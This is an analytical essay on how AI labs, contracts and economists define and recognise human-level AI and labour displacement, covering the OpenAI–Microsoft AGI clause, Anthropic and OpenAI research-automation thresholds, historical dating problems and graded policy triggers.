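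Profit is easier to check than how a machine compares with humans at most work, but it doesn't measure capability. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, or earn nothing by giving away a machine as capable as any worker. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement that October, which took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The commentator M.G. Siegler puts that share at 20 per cent, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to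 object.

The panel addressed this conflict of interest but left the definition vague. The Decoder noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria, and OpenAI declined to tell The Verge how they would be chosen, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The process also began only if OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel would not have looked for it on its own.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI.

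| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's programming interface through other clouds | Not until AGI | Allowed |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

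The April announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. The inference is sound for the payments, which now end on a fixed date whatever OpenAI builds, but less certain for the research methods, because the announcement doesn't mention them.

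The published statements don't show that the difficulty of recognising AGI was the deciding reason for renegotiating. The companies said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty, which fits the idea that a date is easier to work with than a definition of AGI. But they had other reasons too. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft had hinted at disputing Amazon and OpenAI's cloud deal. Siegler thought the new terms would also help OpenAI present itself to investors before going public.

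By then the clause had already lost its original purpose. OpenAI's website had once said that Microsoft accepted a request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity", but since October 2025 Microsoft's licence had also covered models built after AGI. The clause now only determined when certain payments and exclusive rights would end, which a fixed date could do without a panel.

### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

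Anthropic used a threshold of human equivalence to decide when its models needed stronger safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A model would cross the policy's threshold for AI that does AI research if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling".

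Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used to train the best models, counting better methods that get more out of the same hardware as added computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling averaged about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such progress in one, or roughly a thousandfold (35² = 1,225). In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for the ability to automate an entry-level researcher and the ability to cause dramatic acceleration, with the first as the lower threshold.

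That lower threshold is much more specific than OpenAI's charter, since it names the job, the employer and the place of work. Anthropic could also ask people who knew the job well, but it did not specify how much supervision the machine could have, even though entry-level researchers receive a lot.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 safety report for the model, shows how hard the threshold was to apply. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. In the final count, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding software.

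Five of the 16 had at first suggested that it might be possible or had already happened. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. Those explanations may well be right, but following up only with people who gave one answer can lower their number and cannot raise it. And if nearly a third of a small group of insiders misjudged the threshold at first, its wording did little to settle the question. The staff also worked for the company that would have to provide the extra safeguards.

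Anthropic partly avoided the problem by acting before it had an answer. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to the threshold, and it promised to write the sabotage risk reports for them that crossing it would have required. A company can do this when the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm of being wrong. Halting development before having an answer would be much harder to justify.

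In later documents, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, instead of whether a model can replace a junior researcher. This closely resembles the higher threshold of 2024, which was two years of progress in one, so Anthropic in effect kept only the harder test.

A good argument for the change is that the policy is meant to prevent AI from advancing faster than people can make it safe, and a company could automate a junior job without causing that. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 40 working and 60 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff four times as productive, the project takes 70 days (10 working and 60 waiting), so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did all the staff's work instantly, the project would still take 60 days, and progress would be less than twice as fast.

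In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the pace of research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

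METR's later study inside the company makes that judgement look less secure, because its central estimate is exactly at the threshold. The two assessments also used different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with an imagined version of the same company without AI, which nobody can observe. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period, when researchers were already using some AI and other conditions also differed.

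The word "sustained" adds a delay, because a doubling that lasts three months could reflect one lucky discovery or a delivery of new chips. Anthropic would have to wait to see whether it continued. If that took a year, the field would have made two years' progress at the previous rate before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The entry-level test was vague, but it at least concerned what a model could do on the day of its release.

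### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made the most specific announcement that a machine had reached a human level. In October 2025, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

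The definition leaves out much of what makes an intern useful, such as learning on the job and noticing that a task makes no sense. It also leaves out judging which approach to an open question is worth pursuing, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to do. The announcement is therefore consistent with that experiment, since OpenAI claimed only that its system could do work someone else had already defined.

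OpenAI published some evidence that the system still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In OpenAI's later figures, discussed above, agents succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks of that length. If people were still intervening in at least half of the successes, agents completed fewer than 18 per cent of these tasks without help. These tasks are also short compared with the few days mentioned in the definition.

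OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and excluded cases with unclear outcomes. That may have inflated the agents' measured success rate, because vague tasks with no clear result are probably among the hardest to delegate.

The figure that attracted the most attention is even weaker evidence of equivalence. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. This measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrongly described the figure as agents producing more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly treats it as a measure of how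 much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI was more careful than some of its readers, warning that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures indicated. It added that growth in its computing power could explain some of the increase in experiments, and that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Even so, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that one company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the result, and the company had an interest in meeting a target its chief executive had announced.

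The same problem will return in 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that when they build the fully autonomous researcher, they will "define what that means". Without a definition, no result would count as missing the target, so outsiders who want to test the claim would need OpenAI to publish the tasks and the pass mark beforehand.

No contract or safety rule appears to have depended on the intern announcement. OpenAI did restrict its work that summer, but because of security incidents and a threshold based on a particular danger rather than equivalence with a human worker. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities as defined in its safety framework, and from then on it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. OpenAI did this without waiting to be certain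 that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The restriction had less effect on research overall than on Astra. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of that fall. So even when a company acts on a threshold early, most of the activity it meant to restrain can move elsewhere.

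### Research led by Claude

Anthropic chose to publish a running measure instead of announcing a single milestone. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. With a running measure, nobody has to declare the moment of equivalence, and readers can see whether the share is rising.

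The share rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, which is 4.7 doublings, or one about every five and a half weeks. Such growth could not continue for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100 per cent. This series comes closer than any other published one to Saner and Wallach's first condition, although it covers only one kind of work at one company.

However, the share of projects counted as led by Claude could jump without much change in what Claude does. Suppose a rater scores Claude's part in each project from 0 to 100 and counts it as leading at 70 or above. If a quarter of the projects score between 65 and 69, a five-point improvement brings them all to at least 70, and the share rises by 25 percentage points. Publishing the distribution of scores would show whether this had happened.

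Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. They might overrate Claude's contribution, or underrate human decisions that left no written record, such as when two researchers dropped an idea in conversation. The problem is more serious when Anthropic changes the rating model, because a higher share could then mean either that Claude leads more research or that the new model gives higher ratings for the same work. To find out which, Anthropic could have the old and new models score the same projects, and ask people outside the company to score a sample.

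A large share helps Anthropic market Claude, but it also invites regulation, and the company has been calling for the industry to slow down. An outsider cannot tell from these motives which way the ratings might be biased, so there is good reason to check them directly.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, while AGI still had a legal meaning in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Altman told *Forbes* that his company had basically built AGI or come very close to it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed. Altman then said he had meant this spiritually, not literally. Neither company announced that it had asked for a verdict from the expert panel, the only body set up to judge such a claim, so the panel apparently never gave one.

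The following month, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, how soon an AI system could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that he thought we had already achieved AGI. He had in mind something like a simple app that became hugely popular for a while and then failed, which counted only because Fridman had not said how long the company had to last. Huang gave 100,000 such AI agents no chance of building Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI systems run, so he had a commercial interest in the answer.

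The test results cited in September were much more precise. The non-profit foundation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI models scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates" the test.

ARC Prize's post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

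Both scores are legitimate, but the lower one is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one is closer to what an employer would want to know, since a firm that bought the model could use OpenAI's software too. But few employers pay anyone to solve unfamiliar puzzles, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how many of a firm's tasks Astra could take over, how often it would fail or what it would cost.

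## Does recognition only in retrospect make the idea useless for analysis?

The AGI clause tied money to an event that there was no agreed way to recognise. Saner and Wallach's idea may have a similar weakness, since they thought people might recognise a functional singularity only in retrospect. How much this matters depends on why hindsight is necessary and how someone wants to use the idea.

### The war that began in 1618

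If poor data are the only obstacle, better statistics will shorten the wait. But some things about the present are unknowable until later, however good the data are.

The philosopher Arthur Danto explained why in 1962 by imagining an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. In May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two of the emperor's governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. The Chronicler could have recorded the fall in perfect detail but could not have written that the Thirty Years War began that day, because the war had not yet lasted thirty years. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements that describe an event by referring to later ones.

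Biology has the same problem as human history. *What did Danto show?* gives an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about how species form. When a few animals become separated from the rest of their population, even a biologist who knew everything about them could not say whether a new species had begun, because that depends on what happens to their descendants over many generations.

"A sustained acceleration in displacement began in 2026" is also a narrative sentence, because "sustained" refers to later years. Even a perfect count of the tasks that machines took over in 2026 could not show that it was true. But an economist with good data could establish in January 2027 that machines took over twice as many tasks in 2026 as in 2025, because that claim refers only to those two years.

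The delay in recognition is therefore partly a matter of logic, but its length depends on the definition. Suppose machines have taken over 1 per cent of the functions on a fixed list, and the share doubles every year. An analyst who requires three years of such growth can confirm the start when the share reaches 8 per cent. One who requires five years has to wait until it reaches 32 per cent. The shorter requirement gives an earlier answer, but an analyst who uses it will mistake temporary surges for lasting change more often.

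The logical limit does not rule out forecasting either. A diplomat in 1618 could not have known that the war would last thirty years, but had reasons to expect a long one. For example, the truce between Spain and the Dutch was due to expire in 1621.

*What did Danto show?* distinguishes this limit from the lack of a suitable concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scratched rocks and heaps of debris that a glacier had left there. He later wrote that "a house burnt down by fire did not tell its story more plainly". The glacier had melted thousands of years earlier, so Darwin could have recognized its traces without waiting for any later event if he had known what glaciers do.

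Like Darwin, economists may already have the important evidence but not think to look at it. If so, Saner and Wallach's idea can help even without predicting a date, because it directs attention to how standardised jobs have become.

*What did Danto show?* concludes that the limit Danto found has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. This is reasonable for historians, who can wait. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, Danto wanted to show that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to historical knowledge make that knowledge possible. But both works are about understanding the past, whereas a finance minister has to set next year's budget before the relevant history has happened.

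### If someone forecast it correctly

The second part of Saner and Wallach's definition, the growing inability to forecast and agree on policy, creates a different difficulty, because the effect of a successful forecast depends on how one reads those words.

Suppose an economist publishes a forecast of the share of functions that machines will take over in each year until 2040, and every figure turns out to be right. If the definition requires people to become unable to forecast events, this success is evidence that no functional singularity took place, though not conclusive evidence, because one accurate forecast among thousands may be luck. People can also foresee that forecasting is about to become harder. Meteorologists do this when they run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and find that the results diverge after three days.

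On this reading, a period isn't a functional singularity if people can forecast reliably throughout it. That we can recognize one only in retrospect then follows largely from the definition, so Saner and Wallach's concession would tell us little about how good economists' data or methods are.

If the definition instead concerns forecasting and agreeing on policy, an accurate forecast of displacement does not weaken the claim. Demographers, for example, know decades in advance roughly how many people will reach retirement age, because those people are already alive, but governments still struggle to agree on pension reforms. An accurate forecast of displacement could even make agreement harder, since each group would know what it stood to lose.

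The comparison with an event horizon favours the reading about events, but the reading about policy is more useful to an analyst. Under the policy reading, forecasting a functional singularity well does not count against its being one.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Saner and Wallach hoped that attention to the causes of equivalence would help in "forestalling a functional singularity". If schools and employers took their advice and it worked, the singularity would never happen, and there would be nothing to recognise even in retrospect.

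The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to judge such a warning afterwards. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several years and hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some critics concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, because countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that others had paid for.

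Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating their assumptions about policy. The forecast "Displacement will double every two years if schools and employers change nothing" does not become false when they change something. Researchers could test it, though imperfectly, by comparing places that acted with places that did not. The test would be imperfect because firms everywhere can buy much the same machines.

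A warning can also bring displacement forward, because an employer who reads that rivals are about to automate may decide to do so first.

### Four uses for the idea

The idea is useful for describing history even if a functional singularity can be recognized only in retrospect. Historians often write narrative sentences, which describe events in light of later ones, and a historian in 2060 could call a period a "functional singularity" once its course was well known.

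Recognition only in retrospect also matters little to researchers testing a theory. The convergence argument implies that, among jobs machines could do about equally well, employers automated the more standardised ones first. Researchers could check this against old job descriptions and employment records without deciding whether a functional singularity has occurred. They would need to choose their measure of standardisation before looking at the results, because they could easily find one that fits afterwards.

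Late recognition is a bigger problem for prediction. A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of a functional singularity by 2035 may have to wait until 2040 or later to find out what happened. Forecasters improve by learning from their mistakes, and they will learn little if they find out only every fifteen years whether they were right. Without an agreed threshold for a functional singularity, they may never find out.

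Retrospective dating does the most damage to the idea's use as a trigger for policy. A law meant to take effect at the start of a functional singularity would be useless if nobody could identify the start until years later.

### Acting before there is proof

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not wait for such a moment in the case of AGI. Their 2025 essay compares AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works, and the first bombs affected the war within weeks. With AGI, they expect that no capability threshold will stand out as the important one, and that the economic effects will arrive over decades as firms develop products, train staff and reorganise. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

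The history of the AGI clause fits this argument, since Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced a capability threshold with fixed dates for some of their terms. But the argument applies less well to a functional singularity, which is defined by displacement rather than by what a machine can do in a laboratory. If machines were taking over workplace functions at an exponential rate, the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would already be well advanced, and a government would have good reason to act. However, it would find out late. Laboratory results come earlier but are a poor guide to what will happen at work.

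In the July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan restated the position with an exception. He said nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan did not think that recursive self-improvement would by itself cost people their jobs. The term covers different achievements, from a system that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work to one that replaces the creativity of AI researchers all over the world. Even the second kind of system would face delays outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. He also expected AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving, because firms had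 not yet adapted to the ones they had.

The exception makes the framework harder to rely on. A minister who plans for gradual change needs to know whether the discontinuity has happened, and that might also become clear only in retrospect. METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before could be an early sign of a discontinuity or a temporary surge. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called early warning systems for recursive self-improvement important.

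In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem with waiting to see, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control because people and institutions adapt to it, and some of them come to benefit from keeping it. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims handlers with software. In the first year it can rehire them, as the employers Marcus describes did with their staff. Ten years later the handlers have retired or changed careers, nobody has trained successors, and the software supplier lobbies against any new restriction. A government that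 waits for ten years of data before deciding whether the change was harmful will be able to do little about it by then.

Collingridge also proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his solutions. He recommended decisions that people can correct later, which he called corrigible. He wanted society to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that still work tolerably well when someone has made a mistake, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one with a few large, specialised units. The insurer could follow this advice by introducing the software in some of its offices and continuing to train claims handlers in the others.

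Early action doesn't require proof either. If a retraining programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses if heavy displacement occurred, it is worth paying for once the chance of heavy displacement exceeds 10 per cent. A programme that costs $8 billion and prevents the same losses needs a chance above 80 per cent. A government that insisted on near certainty would reject the $1 billion programme even when heavy displacement was very likely.

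### Recessions and the Industrial Revolution

Criticising the idea for needing hindsight may seem unfair. Economists date recessions months after they begin, and historians dated the Industrial Revolution long after it began, yet few people would call either concept useless.

People who lived through the Industrial Revolution noticed the machines. In the 1810s the Luddites broke textile machinery that threatened their trades. The economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*. In it he admitted that he had changed his mind and argued that replacing labour with machines could harm workers.

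The leading economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all wrongly expected growth to end, though they had good reasons. Ricardo argued that a growing population has to farm worse land, which makes food more expensive. Employers must then pay higher wages so that workers can eat, profits fall, and eventually nobody has a reason to invest.

This was a sensible account of the economy they knew. Wrigley (2003) calls such economies organic because people made almost everything from plants and animals, so the land's productivity limited output. Cloth came from wool or flax, and much of the heat came from wood. In his account, the Industrial Revolution removed the constraint that had worried Malthus. Coal was a large part of the reason, since a mine supplies heat without taking up fields or forests.

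Better statistics might not have helped the economists much. Modern estimates suggest that British output per person grew by only about half a per cent a year, or less, between 1760 and 1830, and one bad harvest could cancel several years of that growth. If annual growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, confirming a rise of half a point would take about (1.96 × 3 / 0.5)², or 138, years by the calculation used earlier for productivity.

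The name also took time to become common. French writers used it early in the nineteenth century and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845, but it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* appeared in 1884. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes the debate that followed over whether protectionist trade policy had fostered or hindered industrialisation. The concept gave historians a subject to debate and explain, but it arrived roughly a century too late to help the weavers.

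Slow change is also easy to overlook because people get used to it. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, borrows the term "shifting baselines" from conservationists. A young fisherwoman thinks a small catch is normal because she never saw the larger catches of the past. Similarly, few people today notice the absence of telephone operators, laundresses and bus conductors. The early stages of an exponential process could go unnoticed in the same way, though its later stages would be harder to overlook.

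The concept of a recession is useful for policy as well as history, but the reasons do not apply to a functional singularity. Economists measure recessions with established monthly data series, and they can check whether a proposed warning sign appeared before most of the more than thirty American recessions since 1854. A functional singularity has no agreed data series and no past example.

Governments can respond to a recession without first identifying it. When people lose their jobs, they claim unemployment benefits and pay less tax, so public money starts to support the economy months before the NBER committee that dates recessions for the record makes its announcement. The lesson from recessions is to find a measurable quantity that a policy can respond to directly, even if the event gets its name and date later.

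### Lost tasks and new ones

Saner and Wallach came close to suggesting such a quantity when they compared how fast machines reach equivalence with how fast new workplace functions for people appear. If machines keep reaching equivalence faster than new functions appear, there may not be enough work that only people can do.

This comparison doesn't require exponential growth or a collapse in forecasting. If machines become equivalent to people in five functions a year and only four new ones appear, the shortage grows by one function a year, and an economist can report it annually. A country could have a serious shortage without ever meeting the definition of a functional singularity.

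Speed matters even when new jobs appear as fast as old ones disappear. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. An occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs if employers stop hiring for it, and young people can train for the new work instead. If machines take over 6 per cent of jobs a year and equally many new ones appear, there is enough work for everybody, but many people will have to change occupation in mid-career. Weber makes the same point about AI, that new jobs can replace old ones smoothly only if change is slow enough for young people to train for them.

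Nobody counts equivalences, but economists have measured something similar. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated how fast automation had reduced demand for labour in the United States (the displacement effect) and how fast new tasks had increased it (the reinstatement effect).

They started from the total that employers pay for labour, which equals the value an industry adds multiplied by labour's share of it. In their model, the labour share s is

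s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (r/w)^(1−σ))

Here Γ is roughly the share of tasks that people do, w and r are the costs of labour and capital, each adjusted for its productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 1, the labour share equals Γ. Automation lowers Γ, and new tasks for people raise it.

Suppose Γ is 0.6, σ is 0.8, and labour and capital initially cost the same, so that the labour share is 60 per cent. If labour then becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital and people keep the same tasks, the formula gives a labour share of 60.5 per cent. If the industry's actual share falls to 58 per cent, the change in costs cannot explain the fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo would attribute the 2.5-point difference to a change in which tasks people do.

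They made this calculation for each industry, counting falls in people's share of tasks as displacement and rises as reinstatement, and then combined the results. The figures are average effects on the demand for labour.

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% a year | 0.47% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% a year | 0.35% a year | 0.35% a year |

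For the first forty years, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, which is close to Saner and Wallach's description of the past two centuries. In the next thirty, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the net loss was about 10 per cent of labour demand.

This was not a functional singularity. If displacement grew by a constant percentage each year, from 0.48 per cent a year in the middle of the first period to 0.70 per cent in the middle of the second, it would double about every 64 years. That growth is slow, though two averages can't show whether it was exponential. The net loss describes how much weaker the demand for labour was than it would have been if people had kept the same share of the tasks. About 40 million more Americans still had jobs in 2017 than in 1987, because the population and the economy had grown.

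The figures also depend on several assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe tasks directly, so anything else that lowers the labour share can look like displacement, including rising monopoly profits or firms moving their most labour-intensive work abroad. They checked their estimates against separate measures of automation and new tasks, which makes the interpretation more credible but does not rule out these other causes.

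They also assumed that, over any five-year period, an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. If automation reduces an industry's demand for labour by 5 per cent and new tasks raise it by 3 per cent, the method records displacement of 2 per cent and no reinstatement. The net figure is right, but the method understates both effects.

Later estimates differ. The World Economic Forum (2020) reports figures from Acemoglu and Restrepo of 16 per cent for displacement and 10 per cent for reinstatement from 1987 to 2016. The reinstatement figure is close to the earlier one, but the earlier displacement rate of 0.70 per cent a year would have added up to about 20 per cent. Displacement outpaced reinstatement in both sets of estimates, but the size of the gap, which a policy would have to respond to, is much less certain.

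A single national figure also doesn't show who gets the new work. The article on the World Economic Forum's website quotes Acemoglu as saying that many of the new jobs created by technology from the 1960s to the 1980s benefited low-skilled workers, while new tasks after that came more slowly and benefited the highly skilled. Displacement and reinstatement could therefore balance while one group lost tasks and another gained them.

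The measure also lags, because five-year averages reduce noise but respond slowly to change. If displacement jumped from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, the five-year average would show only 0.7 per cent after two years. With exponential growth, the average never catches up. If displacement doubled every year, the average would always be less than 40 per cent of the current rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo published their results in 2019, about three decades after the start of the period in which they found the imbalance.

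### Triggers set in advance

A government can use an imperfect measure if it does not base its whole response on one reading. It can decide in advance to take small steps when the evidence is weak and larger ones as it gets stronger.

American unemployment insurance already works this way. Most states normally pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under one optional rule, a state adds up to 13 weeks when its unemployment rate averages at least 6.5 per cent over three months and is at least a tenth higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8 per cent, the extension rises to as much as 20 weeks. The extension ends when unemployment falls, and nobody has to decide whether the state is in a recession or what caused it.

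The Sahm rule shows the risk of relying on a single trigger. Sahm designed it to trigger automatic payments to households at the start of a recession, and she proposed payments worth about 0.7 per cent of GDP in the first year. If her proposal had been law in July 2024, the government would have sent out about $200 billion when no recession had begun. A rule with several steps could have started with a smaller payment and added to it only after further evidence.

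A similar scheme for displacement could use the gap between displacement and reinstatement. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Gap, per cent of labour demand a year | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 for one year | Survey employers every quarter about the tasks they have automated | Low |
| Above 1 for two years | Pay for retraining and extend unemployment benefits | Moderate, and the government can end both |
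| Above 2 for three years | Shift taxes from wages to capital and introduce permanent income support | High, and hard to reverse |

Requiring more years of evidence for more drastic steps works badly against exponential growth, even though it seems prudent. Suppose the gap starts at 0.5 and doubles every year. The government begins its surveys after one year, when the gap is 1. It starts to pay for retraining after three years, when the gap is 4, and changes the tax system after five, when the gap is 16. The waiting times bring back the delay that the triggers were supposed to avoid.

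A better rule would shorten the wait when the reading is very high. If the measurement error is about 0.5 points, a gap of 0.6 could easily be noise, so it is worth waiting for another year of data, but a gap of 4 is almost certainly real. The government could also begin the slow preparations for a drastic step, such as drafting the law and building the payment system, when it takes the previous step.

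Graded triggers still require someone to choose the numbers. The designers of unemployment insurance could study many past recessions, but anyone designing triggers for displacement would have to guess and then revise. They would also need to prevent manipulation. If a trigger raised taxes on automation, firms would have a reason to describe their software as helping staff rather than replacing them. Firms would find it harder to influence household surveys and tax records than their own reports.

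Setting the triggers early would help if people become less able to agree on policy, as Saner and Wallach suggest, because a rule already passed will continue to operate while they argue. But the same disagreement could make a badly chosen rule hard to correct, so legislators would do well to include an expiry date and a simple procedure for changing the trigger values.
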